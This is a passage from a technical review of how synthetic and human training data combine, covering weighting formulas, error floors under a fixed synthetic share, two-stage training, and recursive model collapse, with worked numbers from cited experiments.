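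The researchers' fits support the same conclusion. For models trained on the 90-degree surrogate data alone, they estimated that the error levels off at 2.0 with the tiny penalty and at 1.0 when they chose the penalty using a validation set. A model that always predicts zero also has an error of 1.0. Language models already have regularisers such as weight decay, so Stein's paradox gives little reason to add unrelated text to their training data.

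The calculation also assumes that the synthetic sample's errors are independent of the human sample's. Suppose the generator learned only from the same 100 human examples and produces data centred on their average. The error is then d/n + w²d/m, which is lowest at w = 0. Under the earlier formula, a weight of 0.47 would cut the error to 0.53, but the actual error would be 1.02. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, compare this situation to bootstrapping, or resampling a data set, which cannot add information to the original. Text generators have usually learned from much more human writing than the developer's own sample, and any new information comes from that additional writing.

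### A general formula for the error

Most learners have no exact formula, so Jain and colleagues proposed an approximate one:

error ≈ E* + w² · S∞ + [(1 − w)² · H_n^(1/β) + w² · (S_m − S∞)^(1/β)]^β

E* is the lowest error that unlimited target data could give. H_n is the excess error on the target after training on n target examples alone. S_m is the excess error on the target after training on m surrogate examples alone, and it approaches S∞ as m grows. H_n falls as n^(−β), so the exponent β measures how fast the model learns.

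H_n^(1/β) is proportional to 1/n, so it corresponds to the variance d/n in the first example. The bracket adds the two sources' variances, each multiplied by its squared weight, and the outer exponent turns the sum back into an error. The term w² · S∞ is the squared bias, which more data does not remove. With β = 1 and S∞ = Δ², this is the formula for estimating a mean.

To predict the best weight, a developer needs training runs on each source separately but none on mixtures:

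1. Train on target samples of several sizes and fit E* + B · n^(−β) to the test errors.
2. Train on surrogate samples of several sizes, test on target data and fit a similar curve. The level where it flattens, minus E*, is S∞.
3. Put the fitted values into the formula and find the w with the lowest predicted error.

The researchers then trained models on actual mixtures with a range of weights, averaged the errors over ten runs at each setting, and compared them with the predictions.

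In one set of experiments, a logistic regression model classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The surrogate data was either film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or book reviews from Goodreads. The model received each review as 884 numbers, which recorded its adjectives and a small language model's summary of its meaning. The fits gave β = 0.27 and E* = 0.101. S∞ was 0.148 for Rotten Tomatoes and 0.101 for Goodreads, so the book reviews were the better substitute for IMDB reviews despite the difference in subject. This may be because the researchers used only one-star and five-star book reviews, which are easy to tell apart.

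Slow learning limits how much the surrogate reviews can help. If the human-only excess error is 0.08 and surrogate reviews are unlimited, the formula gives a best weight of 0.16 for Rotten Tomatoes and an excess error of 0.077, about what 17% more IMDB reviews would achieve. For Goodreads, the weight is 0.24 and the error is 0.075. If β were 1, the best weight for Rotten Tomatoes would be 0.35 and the error would fall to 0.052. Hoffmann et al. and Besiroglu et al. fitted data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 for language models, which are much closer to 0.27 than to 1.

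The fitted gap also depends on the learner. With a small neural network in place of logistic regression, S∞ for Rotten Tomatoes fell from 0.148 to 0.095, mostly because E* rose from 0.101 to 0.145. The two models approach almost the same total error on Rotten Tomatoes reviews alone, 0.249 and 0.240. Both components are extrapolations to infinite data, and an error in E* directly affects S∞.

The formula predicted the error for mixtures well in most of the experiments, which also included survival prediction for cancer patients, with women as the target and men as the surrogate. It is an approximation, though, because it uses the target data's β for both sources, and the two fitted exponents often differed somewhat. Jain and colleagues expect it to fail where the exponents differ a lot. The formula also assumes that the model is large enough to reach the lowest possible error. For smaller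 models, they suggest adding a term that shrinks as the number of parameters grows, as in the basic scaling law.

### Tuning on human data

Instead of using the formula, a developer can try several weights and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. For ridge regression, Jain and colleagues proved that this finds a nearly optimal weight when samples are large, because the theory's error predictions are accurate at all the weights at once.

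The held-out examples have to be human-written, because a synthetic validation set would measure the distance to the synthetic distribution and would favour a weight near 1 however wide the gap between synthetic and human text. Odunlami and colleagues conclude the same from their image experiments, calling real data irreplaceable for validation and for choosing between models.

This requirement takes examples away from training, which matters when human data is scarce. The IMDB experiments used 10,000 reviews for validation, and a developer with that many spare reviews might prefer to train on them. A much smaller validation set is often enough, because the error changes slowly near the best weight. The developer can also return the held-out examples to the training set once the weight is fixed.

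### How the best weight changes as human data grows

If both samples in the first example grow a hundredfold, to 10,000 human and 90,000 synthetic examples, and Δ² stays at 0.5, human data alone gives an error of 0.0100. The best synthetic weight, 0.02, lowers the error only to 0.0098. Pooling gives 0.406, about forty times the error from human data alone. With the smaller samples, pooling halved the error at the same 90% synthetic share.

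*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same weighted objective for linear regression and concluded that weighting does not prevent model collapse, defined there as larger training sets no longer improving performance. In its experiment with 10,000 human examples and 100 dimensions, the best synthetic weight was close to zero. Any fixed synthetic weight above zero leaves an error floor, and *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves a similar result for a fixed synthetic share.

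These findings are compatible with Jain and colleagues' more hopeful ones, because in both the best weight for synthetic data shrinks towards zero as human data accumulates. Jain and colleagues focused on developers who have little human data, while Dohmatob and colleagues considered what happens when the training set grows without limit. One of Dohmatob and colleagues' formulas is misprinted or mistaken. As written, it makes the best synthetic weight tend to 1 as the data grows, which contradicts their text and experiment. The formula for estimating a mean gives the limit of zero that they describe.

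How fast the weight should shrink is less clear. *Beyond Real Data* assumes unlimited synthetic data and studies kernel regression, a flexible method that predicts from the similarity between examples. The number of synthetic examples that minimises its upper bound on the error grows roughly as n^(3/4). With sixteen times as much human data, the best ratio of synthetic to human examples would therefore fall by about half. In the mean-estimation example with unlimited synthetic data, the corresponding ratio, w*/(1 − w*), would fall by a factor of sixteen. That example uses the exact error, so the slower decline in *Beyond Real Data* may partly result from the bound being loose.

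The paper's main test used brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. A network learned to outline lesions from 100 real scans, plus between a quarter and eight times as much synthetic data from an image generator. As the synthetic share grew, the error on real scans fell and then rose, reaching its lowest point at about two synthetic images per real one, or r = 2/3. Noisier synthetic images made the curve sharper. The theory predicted a best ratio of 1.96, but only with the pixel values on their original scale. After the usual rescaling to unit variance, it predicted 0.12. The researchers acknowledge that the agreement therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The generator had also learned from the other scans from the same source, so the synthetic images could pass on information that the 100 training scans lacked.

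The best weight changes again over repeated rounds of training and generation. He et al. found that human data should get a weight of about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, when each round adds equal amounts of new human and synthetic data. Amin, Bie et al. (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, showed that unequal weights can beat equal ones over repeated rounds, even for estimating a mean. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) derives the best weights for models with more parameters than training examples.

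### Weighting individual examples

A single w gives every synthetic example the same weight, although some are much better than others. Weighting them individually can bring the synthetic distribution closer to the target, which would reduce Δ² in the first example.

In *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024) used a small human sample to weight generated examples for text classification. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write more than 3,000 labelled examples for each of three tasks. They then trained one small classifier on 200 to 400 human examples and another on the generated ones. Each generated example's weight was the probability the first classifier gave its label, divided by the probability the second gave it. An example therefore counts for more if its label fits the human data and is hard to predict from the other generated examples.

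The final classifiers were trained only on generated text, and the human examples were used to set the weights. The table shows their accuracy on human-written test sets.

| Task | Few human examples | Generated, equal weights | Generated, individual weights | Full human training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 78.1% | 77.4% | 82.1% | 84.7% |
| Irony in tweets | 62.5% | 76.9% | 81.9% | 68.8% |
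| Whether two sentences mean the same | 73.2% | 72.0% | 75.8% | 80.9% |

On two of the tasks, unweighted synthetic text did slightly worse than a few hundred human examples, but weighted synthetic text did better. On irony, even unweighted synthetic tweets beat the full human training set, so a human-written training set is not always better. The method assumes that the generated inputs resemble real ones and corrects only the relation between inputs and labels. Kuo and colleagues did not report training on human and generated examples together, so their results do not show what w should be.

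Weights based on the ratio of two distributions seem to lose much of their effect in deep networks, partly because a network that can fit every training example perfectly can reduce the loss to zero whatever the weights are. Large language models usually see most of their pretraining text only a few times and do not fit it perfectly, so weights should matter more for them.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn each training example's weight from its effect on the target error. They train a model for a while, compute how the target error would change if each example counted slightly more, adjust the weights, and continue training. They extend the result to new data with a simple rule that predicts an example's weight from its content, and weights learned with a small model can carry over to a larger one.

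They applied this to reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer. The training data was about 156,000 comparisons by users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The target was a separate set of preferences on science, mathematics and coding. With human labels only, learned weights cut the loss on held-out target data by 15% compared with equal weights. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also labeled the same comparisons. A weighted mixture of human and Gemini labels did better than both human labels alone and the same mixture with equal weights. The target set had 6,796 examples for learning the weights, many more than a single weight w would need.

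### From small models to pretraining

The evidence for the general formula comes from regressions and small networks, and almost all of the surrogate data was either simulated or human-made. The main exception was an image experiment in which Jain and colleagues used CIFAR-100 photographs as surrogate data for CIFAR-10. The two collections have no categories in common, so a network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images labeled the CIFAR-100 photographs. The fitted S∞ was 0.199, and the formula still predicted the errors of mixtures well. This experiment tested model-made labels on human-made inputs, so it does not show whether the formula holds for model-written text.

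Rewrites fit the assumptions less well than independent samples do. If the generator restates documents in the human sample, the two sources share topics and many chance features. Ten rewrites of one page also contain less new information than rewrites of ten different pages. In both cases, counting documents overstates how much the synthetic sample reduces the variance.

Developers of language models also seldom put w into the loss. They usually set it by choosing how often training samples from each source. Suppose a developer has one billion human tokens and nine billion synthetic ones, can train on ten billion in total, and wants w = 0.62. Training must then draw 3.8 billion human tokens, so it goes through the human text almost four times, while about a third of the synthetic text goes unused. The repetition gives the model more chances to memorise the human text, an effect the formula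 doesn't include.

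## Why a fixed synthetic share can leave an error that more data does not remove

Most of the calculations above assumed a small human sample. Suppose instead that the human and synthetic samples both keep growing and r stays the same. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues proved for linear regression that the excess error then levels off above zero, however small r is. They call this strong model collapse. The remaining error is proportional to r², so it can be serious at a synthetic share of 90% but is negligible for most purposes at 0.1%.

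### Two labelling rules for the same inputs

In their model, each example consists of d numerical inputs and a label that the learner must predict. Human labels are a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². Synthetic labels are a sum with different weights. The inputs have the same distribution in both sources, so the learner cannot use them to tell which rule produced a label. It fits a single set of weights to all n examples, and its error is the average squared gap between its predictions and the human rule on new inputs.

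Write c² for the squared mismatch, the average squared gap between the two rules on the same input. For uncorrelated inputs, more examples than weights and no ridge penalty, their result is equivalent to

error ≈ r²c² + [σ² + r(1 − r)c²] · d/(n − d)

As in the mean-estimation example, pooling moves the learned rule a fraction r of the way from the human rule to the synthetic one, so the squared bias is r²c² however many examples there are. The bracket contains the noise around this intermediate rule. It includes ordinary label noise and the disagreement between the human and synthetic rules, which acts as noise in the pooled data. The error from this noise shrinks as n grows.

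With d = 100 and both σ² and c² equal to 1, the formula gives these errors.

| Training examples | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.131 | 0.389 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.263 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.251 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.010 | 0.250 |

The floor equals the ordinary sampling error at about σ²/(r²c²) examples per weight. If c² = σ², that is 4 examples per weight at r = 0.5, 100 at r = 0.1 and a million at r = 0.001. Dohmatob and colleagues say that one synthetic example in 1,000 is enough to cause collapse. Their theorem supports this, but the floor at that share is a millionth of c².

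Whether such a small floor counts as "model collapse" depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight meanings of the term in 28 papers, including a catastrophic rise in error, any rise in error, and a change in the scaling law. A floor of a millionth of c² is collapse under the last two definitions, but it is far from catastrophic.

The full theorem also covers correlated inputs and a ridge penalty. It splits the error into the usual bias and variance plus an extra term, which is zero when the two rules agree or when r = 0. In the paper's simulations, the measured errors followed the theoretical curves closely.

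### Model size and the interpolation threshold

To study model size, Dohmatob and colleagues passed the inputs through a fixed random transformation that produces m features, and trained only the m weights on those features. This is a simplified stand-in for a neural network of width m. At m = n, the interpolation threshold, the model has just enough weights to fit every training label exactly, including the noise. Without a ridge penalty, the error at this threshold goes to infinity, even with purely human data.

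When m is below n, poor synthetic data generally harms larger models more, because they can reproduce more of its faults. When m is above n, making the model larger can reduce the harm but never eliminate it.

The best model size also depends on the quality of the synthetic data. One set of calculations used 500 examples and 600 inputs. When 50 of the examples were synthetic, the largest models did best if c² was 0.1 or less, but medium-sized models did best at 0.5 and 1. When 200 or 400 were synthetic, medium-sized models did best even if the synthetic data was fairly good. Very small models never did best, because they could not learn the human rule well.

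The researchers next trained a language model, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), on BabiStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They used it to generate new stories from the same prompts, which gave a story's beginning and the characters' names. They mixed the generated stories with BabiStories at 11 synthetic shares, including 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, and trained 12-layer models on up to about 4 billion tokens.

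Even moderate synthetic shares slowed the fall in loss. Dohmatob and colleagues expected the curves to flatten eventually, or at least to fall much more slowly, but they report only that the fall was delayed, not that it stopped. The experiment also contained no human writing, since the "real" stories came from Mixtral-8x7B, a larger language model. This is still a reasonable test of the theory, which needs only two different distributions, but the loss measures how well a small model imitates a larger one.

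Another test compared models with 12, 18 and 24 layers, all trained only on synthetic stories. The deeper models had lower loss below about 10 billion tokens, and the shallower ones had lower loss above about 30 billion. The researchers interpret this as the predicted reversal at the interpolation threshold. But if each token counts as an example, the theory predicts a threshold of one token per parameter, and the curves crossed at between 50 and 240 tokens per parameter. The researchers also say that the shallower models overfitted less, so the deeper ones may have been memorising particular stories as well as learning the generator's faults. Since r was 1 throughout, the test provides little evidence about mixtures.

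### Four parts of the error during training

Dohmatob and colleagues analysed the best fit to a complete data set. Language models instead learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of examples. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, by Jichu Li and Difan Zou (2026), covers SGD for the same kind of problem, with shared inputs and two labelling rules. The learner uses each example once, in random order, and takes smaller steps as training proceeds.

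The case of a single weight shows where the floor comes from. Human examples pull the weight towards the right value, and synthetic examples pull it towards a value that is off by δ. If each step closes a fraction γ of the remaining distance, the average error after t steps is

(1 − γ)^t · (starting error) + r · [1 − (1 − γ)^t] · δ

With γ = 0.1, only 0.5% of the starting error remains after 50 steps. By then the synthetic examples have contributed an error of 99.5% of rδ, and more steps of the same mixture do not remove it.

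With many weights, Li and Zou's upper bound on the error has four terms.

| Term | Cause | Size, up to constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Starting error that training has not yet removed | Falls towards zero as training continues |
| Variance | Noise in the labels | σ² · D_eff/N_eff |
| Fluctuation | Random alternation between the two rules | r · c² · D_eff/N_eff |
| Drift | Steady pull towards the synthetic rule | Rises towards r² · c² |

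N_eff is n/log n, the number of examples reduced to account for the shrinking steps. D_eff is roughly the number of directions in the inputs that the model has had time to learn, where a direction is a particular combination of the input numbers. D_eff also grows with longer training, but in many standard cases it grows more slowly than N_eff, so the variance and fluctuation terms vanish.

Only drift remains as the data grows, because it comes from the average of the labels, not from sampling noise. Its limit is 1% of c² at r = 0.1, 25% at r = 0.5 and 81% at r = 0.9. Li and Zou also proved a lower bound of the same order, so the floor is not a product of loose estimates. Averaging the weights over all of training with a constant step size leaves a floor of the same order.

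Cross-entropy behaves similarly at low synthetic shares. In the earlier example of a rare word missing from the synthetic text, the excess error with unlimited data is 0.0006 nats at r = 0.1 and 0.006 at r = 0.3, close to the ninefold rise expected if error grows as r². Near r = 1 the two measures no longer behave alike, because cross-entropy may grow without limit while squared error stays finite.

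### Why larger models can show more of the mismatch

Li and Zou also derived a scaling law for models that see only D random combinations of the inputs and train one weight for each:

excess error ∼ D^(1 − a) + N_eff^(1/a − 1) + r² · (1 − D^(1 − b))

D is the number of parameters here, whereas in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula it was the number of training tokens. If the directions are ranked from most to least input variance, the variance along the i-th direction falls as i^(−a), where a is greater than 1. The mismatch is spread over the same directions, and the i-th contributes an amount proportional to i^(−b) to c², where b is also greater than 1. When b is close to 1, much of the mismatch lies in directions along which the inputs vary little.

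The first term is the error from limited model size, and the second is the error from limited data, which human and synthetic examples reduce together. The last term is the drift floor, which grows with D because a larger model has enough parameters to learn some of the generator's faults that a small model misses. The small model cannot represent the finer differences between the rules, so it averages over them.

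This does not mean that a larger model is worse overall. The table ignores constant factors, assumes unlimited data, and sets a = 1.5.

| Parameters D | Human data only | r = 0.9, b = 1.5 | r = 0.9, b = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.870 | 0.671 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.829 | 0.654 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.812 | 0.739 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.810 | 0.785 |

In both synthetic columns, the gap to human data widens as the model grows. The total error still falls slightly with b = 1.5, but with b = 1.25 it is lowest at about 37 parameters and then rises. Taken at face value, the formula implies that very large models eventually do worse only if b is less than a, that is, if the mismatch is concentrated in finer directions than the task.

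The law is accurate to within constant factors only once N_eff exceeds about D^a, where the data term is no larger than the size term. Otherwise it is an upper bound. The law is therefore most reliable for models that would gain little from more data of the same kind. These models are also on the side of the interpolation threshold where Dohmatob and colleagues found larger models to be more vulnerable.

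### Synthetic data first, human data last

The floor disappears if the learner sees all the synthetic examples first and then all the human examples. In the one-weight example, the synthetic stage leaves the weight off by about δ. Each human example then removes a fraction γ of the remaining error, and no synthetic examples push the weight back, so 0.5% of δ remains after 50 human examples. Li and Zou proved that the excess error tends to zero as both samples grow at a fixed r. They restart the step size when the human stage begins, which speeds up the correction, but the floor disappears without a restart too.

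The proof assumes an unlimited supply of human examples, which would be enough to learn the rule without synthetic data. A developer with a fixed human sample cannot remove the whole mismatch this way. Still, the result shows that the training procedure causes part of the error floor. Amin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about classifiers trained over repeated rounds. In that setting, minimising the training error can fail although other learning rules succeed on the same data.

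For a fixed human sample, Li and Zou give an exact condition for the synthetic stage to help. They compare two learners that take identical steps on the same human examples in the same order. One starts from the usual initial weights and the other from the weights that the synthetic stage produced. The synthetic stage lowers the expected error if and only if

(squared bias of the synthetic start) + (its variance) < (squared error of the usual start)

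All three quantities refer to what is left after the human stage, so errors that human examples would correct quickly have little effect on them, while errors in directions that human examples correct slowly have a much larger effect.

With a single weight and inputs of +1 or −1, the condition becomes

δ² + s²/M < e₀²

where M is the number of synthetic examples, s² is the noise variance of their labels and e₀ is the usual starting error. If e₀ and s² are both 1, a mismatch of 0.5 requires only two synthetic examples, a mismatch of 0.9 requires six, and one of 0.99 requires 51. At a mismatch of 1 or more, no number of synthetic examples helps. More human data shrinks the difference between the two learners but does not change which of them wins. With many weights it can, because the directions that matter most depend on how much human data follows.

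Li and Zou describe the benefit as a reduction in bias, since the synthetic stage gives a better starting point. The sampling error still depends on the number of human examples. In their scaling bound for two-stage training, the bias falls faster than with human data alone when b is greater than a. The label noise term falls no faster than it does with human data alone, and no faster than the bias from human-only training. The bound on the total error therefore improves by at most a constant factor.

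The condition also ignores the compute used by the synthetic stage. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of compute on language models with a different kind of synthetic first stage, which used formal languages, cellular automata, reference corpora and code. With the same total compute, training that included the synthetic stage never beat training on natural language alone. Adding the stage to the usual training helped with small amounts of natural text, but the gain had disappeared by one billion tokens. None of this first-stage material imitated human writing, so the mismatch was probably much larger than for a good text generator.

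### Tests on images and Wikipedia text

Li and Zou's simulations used 5,000 inputs and up to 50,000 examples. Under mixed training, the error at 50,000 examples rose roughly in proportion to r², but under the two-stage plan it depended much less on r.

An experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs used shared inputs, as the theory does. A small network, trained on only 5,000 of the images, produced labels for training larger networks. With mixing, the loss on real labels stopped falling at a level that rose with r, while with two-stage training it kept falling. The gap in loss between r = 0.9 and r = 0 grew with network size, especially with more data, as the theory predicts.

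The language experiments used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2, generated 256-token continuations of 32-token passages from the articles. The main comparison used a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words more likely. In the earlier two-word example, the rare word's probability would rise from 10% to 19%. Kang and colleagues, who were trying to produce useful training text, chose a temperature of 0.7.

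The researchers trained models with 16.1 million parameters on up to 393 million tokens, at synthetic shares of r = 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Mixed training gave a higher loss on human text than human-only training at every nonzero share, and the difference was greatest at high shares. Two-stage training reduced the difference and came closer to the human-only curve at large budgets. The models compared had the same total number of training tokens, so the model at r = 0.9 saw a tenth as much human text as the human-only model. The experiment therefore measured the effect of replacing human text with synthetic text, rather than adding synthetic text to a fixed human sample.

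It is also doubtful that drift caused most of the gap. In the regression theory, the inputs do not reveal which rule applies, so the learner has to compromise between the rules. In language, the learner can often recognise the source, especially when the synthetic text was written at a temperature of 1.5. If every training passage comes from one source, the earlier ceiling of 2.3 nats per document at r = 0.9 applies to each 256-token passage, so the gap for a perfect learner is at most 0.009 nats per token. Any gap beyond that must come from the smaller amount of human text or from the limits of a small model.

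Li and Zou tested models with 16.1, 30.0 and 51.1 million parameters at r = 0.9. The larger models lost more from mixing, but mainly at small and intermediate training budgets. They may have lost more because they had more to gain from the human text that the synthetic text replaced. The scaling law, by contrast, is accurate when data is abundant.

In a final experiment, models trained on the same amount of human text whether or not they had first trained on synthetic text. The synthetic stage used about 25, 50, 100 or 200 million tokens, and the human stage that followed used up to 50 million. The researchers varied the quality of the synthetic text mainly by changing the temperature.

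| Synthetic text | Temperature | Effect on loss after the human stage |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0.9 | Lower, with a gain that grew with the synthetic budget |
| Medium quality | 1.5 | Slightly lower at the larger synthetic budgets |
| Low quality | 4.0, with 4-token prompts | Higher |

This pattern fits the condition for a useful starting point. At a temperature of 4.0, the generator samples tokens almost at random, and the human stage did not fully undo the harm. The comparison does not show whether the high-quality synthetic text was the best use of the extra training, because the largest synthetic stage used four times as many tokens as the human stage, and the human-only models received no additional passes over their own text. In Stern and colleagues' experiments, repeating a 100-million-token human corpus gave a lower loss on natural language than any of their synthetic first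 stages.

### How much a floor matters in practice

The theorems describe the limit of unlimited data. A mixture can have an error floor and still be the better choice for any data set that a developer will have. In the regression formula, with d = 100 and σ² = 1 as before but better synthetic data (c² = 0.1), the error with 1,000 human examples alone is 0.111. Adding 1,000 synthetic examples reduces it to 0.079. Adding 9,000 instead gives 0.091, which is still better than using no synthetic data. With 100,000 human examples alone, the error is 0.001, and adding an equal number of synthetic examples raises it to 0.026.

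As a rough rule, a synthetic share of r helps as long as the error from human data alone is greater than r · c². A share that steadily improves results in small experiments could therefore worsen them in a much larger run. How close language models are to the point where synthetic data starts to hurt has to be measured. Kang and colleagues, who call the theory's models stylised, saw no degradation at foreseeable scales when they mixed rewrites with human text, but they did see signs of it with synthetic textbooks.

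The theorems also assume that the human training data follow the target rule exactly. Suppose instead that the human rule differs from the target by a squared gap of 0.04 and the synthetic rule by 0.16, and that the two errors are unrelated. With unlimited data, the mixture's squared error is

0.04 · (1 − r)² + 0.16 · r²

Human data alone leaves a floor of 0.04, while the lowest floor is 0.032, at r = 0.2. If the two errors point in exactly opposite directions, they cancel at r = 1/3 and the floor disappears. An even mixture likewise removed the excess error in the earlier example of a corpus that overused a rare word. Two-stage training would lose this advantage, because a long enough human stage returns the model to the human rule and its floor of 0.04. Web corpora rarely match the text that developers care about, so a theorem that assumes they match cannot show that the best synthetic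 share is zero.

### Whether reweighting removes the floor

Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor from r²c² to w²c². Reweighting therefore removes the floor only if w tends to zero as human data accumulates, as Dohmatob and colleagues argue.

The sampling error from n human examples shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For w²c² to shrink at least as fast, the weight w only has to fall as fast as 1/√n. With a hundred times as much human data, the weight must then be at least ten times smaller. The best weight falls faster, roughly as 1/n once it is small, as in the mean-estimation example.

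Both reweighting and two-stage training require the developer to know which examples are synthetic. Web text rarely comes with reliable labels for this, so the developer may not know r, let alone be able to set w.

Dohmatob and colleagues also examined a method that improves the synthetic labels. It trains a model on the mixture, replaces the synthetic labels with the model's predictions, and repeats. Each round multiplies the squared mismatch by about r², so at r = 0.5 five rounds reduce it to about a thousandth. In their simulations, the error again fell as the data grew, but it stayed higher than when training on the human half alone. The relabelled examples seem to have added little to what the model had already learned from the human examples. When the human share of the mixture approaches zero, the correction fails, and every round adds new sampling error to the errors carried over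 from earlier rounds.

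## Mixing over repeated rounds of training and generation

The regression results above assume a fixed gap between the human rule and the synthetic one. When developers train each model partly on the previous model's output, the gap changes from round to round. Errors can build up, but a better model also produces better training data for the next one.

The synthetic share depends on what developers do with text from earlier rounds. Suppose model 1 trains only on a human corpus, and each model then generates as much text as that corpus contains. If developers replace all earlier text with the new synthetic text, the synthetic share is 100% from model 2 onwards. If they add the new text to the earlier text, the synthetic share for model t is (t − 1)/t, which is 50% for model 2, 75% for model 4 and 90% for model 10. If people also supply new text in every round, the synthetic share can stay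 constant.

### Replacing the human text

The best-known study of this loop is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). In its simplest case, a model learns word frequencies by counting, then generates a sample of the same size to train the next model. A word missing from one sample gets a probability of zero and never returns. If each sample has a million tokens, the earlier word that occurs once in a million tokens has a 37% chance of having disappeared after one sample, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

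If the process continues, only one word remains. Shumailov and colleagues use "early model collapse" for the loss of rare items and "late model collapse" for the convergence to a distribution unlike the original. Rare words start to vanish in the first round, but total collapse takes much longer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the number of rounds before total collapse in the counting model grows with the sample size, so developers with trillions of tokens could train trillions of models before reaching it.

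Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the next 64 tokens after each block. They then fine-tuned the next model on these predictions, which formed a synthetic data set as large as the original. They continued for nine generations and scored every model on human-written test articles.

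The original model had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on human text. Fine-tuning on synthetic text instead gave a perplexity 20 to 28 points above 34, an increase in loss of about 0.46 to 0.60 nats per token. These models were still much better than the one without fine-tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in the 2023 version of the experiment, perplexity rose at first and then fell to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

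In a second series, Shumailov and colleagues added a random 10% of the original data to each new training set, so r was about 91%. Perplexity rose only slightly. These models made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the human text may not explain the whole difference. Still, Dohmatob and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment also showed a large benefit from a small human share.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably worsened the results. Their search kept the five most probable partial continuations at each step, so it favoured likely wording more than random sampling does. Later generations of models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced.

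### Keeping the old text

Human text stays on the web after someone trains a model. So in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding the old data each round with keeping it and adding the new data.

The mathematics is simplest when each model estimates a single number. Let e_t be the error in model t's estimate, and let ε_t be the random error from drawing the t-th sample, with variance V. From the second round on, the sample is centred on the previous model's estimate, so its average differs from the true value by e_(t−1) + ε_t. If each new sample replaces all earlier data, e_t equals this sum. Each round then adds V to the expected squared error, so it is tV after t rounds.

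If data accumulate, model t averages t samples of equal size. The average of the first t − 1 samples is the previous model's estimate, with error e_(t−1). Therefore

e_t = [(t − 1)/t] · e_(t−1) + (1/t) · [e_(t−1) + ε_t] = e_(t−1) + ε_t/t

The random error from round t counts only 1/t as much, so it adds V/t² to the expected squared error. The total is

V · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

As rounds are added, this sum approaches π²/6, or about 1.645, but never exceeds it. Accumulating data limits the growth in error, but the error never falls below that of the first model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same result for linear regression with n examples and d uncorrelated inputs, where V = σ²d/(n − d − 1). *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the argument to a much wider class of models.

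Accumulation keeps the earlier data and also gives later models more data. To separate these two effects, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third plan, in which the latest model generates all the data for the next one, in a set as large as the accumulated one. The error then grows without limit, but slowly, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …

| Squared error relative to model 1 | Model 4 | Model 10 | Model 100 |
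|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, constant size | 4.00 | 10.00 | 100.00 |
| Replace, growing size | 2.08 | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Accumulate | 1.42 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

They then trained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so the "real" data here is not human text. Each new model started from scratch and, in most runs, made one pass over its training data. The table gives losses in nats per token on the original kind of story.

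| Model | Model 1 | Model 4, accumulate | Model 4, replace | Model 4, replace with growing size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| Same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not tested |
| Same, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not tested |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not tested |
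| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

Replacing the stories raised the loss for every model, even when the data set grew. At a temperature of 0.3, the loss reached 9.85 by model 10, a perplexity of about 19,000. With accumulation, the low temperature made almost no difference because the original stories were retained. They make up a quarter of model 4's data, so the earlier ceiling of −log(1 − r) limits a perfect learner's extra loss to 1.4 nats per story, however bad the synthetic stories are.

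Accumulation lowered the loss, although the formula predicts a rise. The most likely reason is that model 4 trained for four times as many steps as model 1. With a fifth of the stories, accumulating three synthetic data sets reduced the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, but making three passes over the original stories reduced it to 1.99. The falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the synthetic stories added anything useful.

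Results for images were less favourable. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulation. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

### Fresh human data and the golden ratio

Replacement and accumulation, as described so far, bring in no new human data. He et al. studied the case where developers collect a fresh human sample in every round but cannot keep the old ones, for example because of privacy rules. Information from earlier human data then reaches the new model only through the previous model's output.

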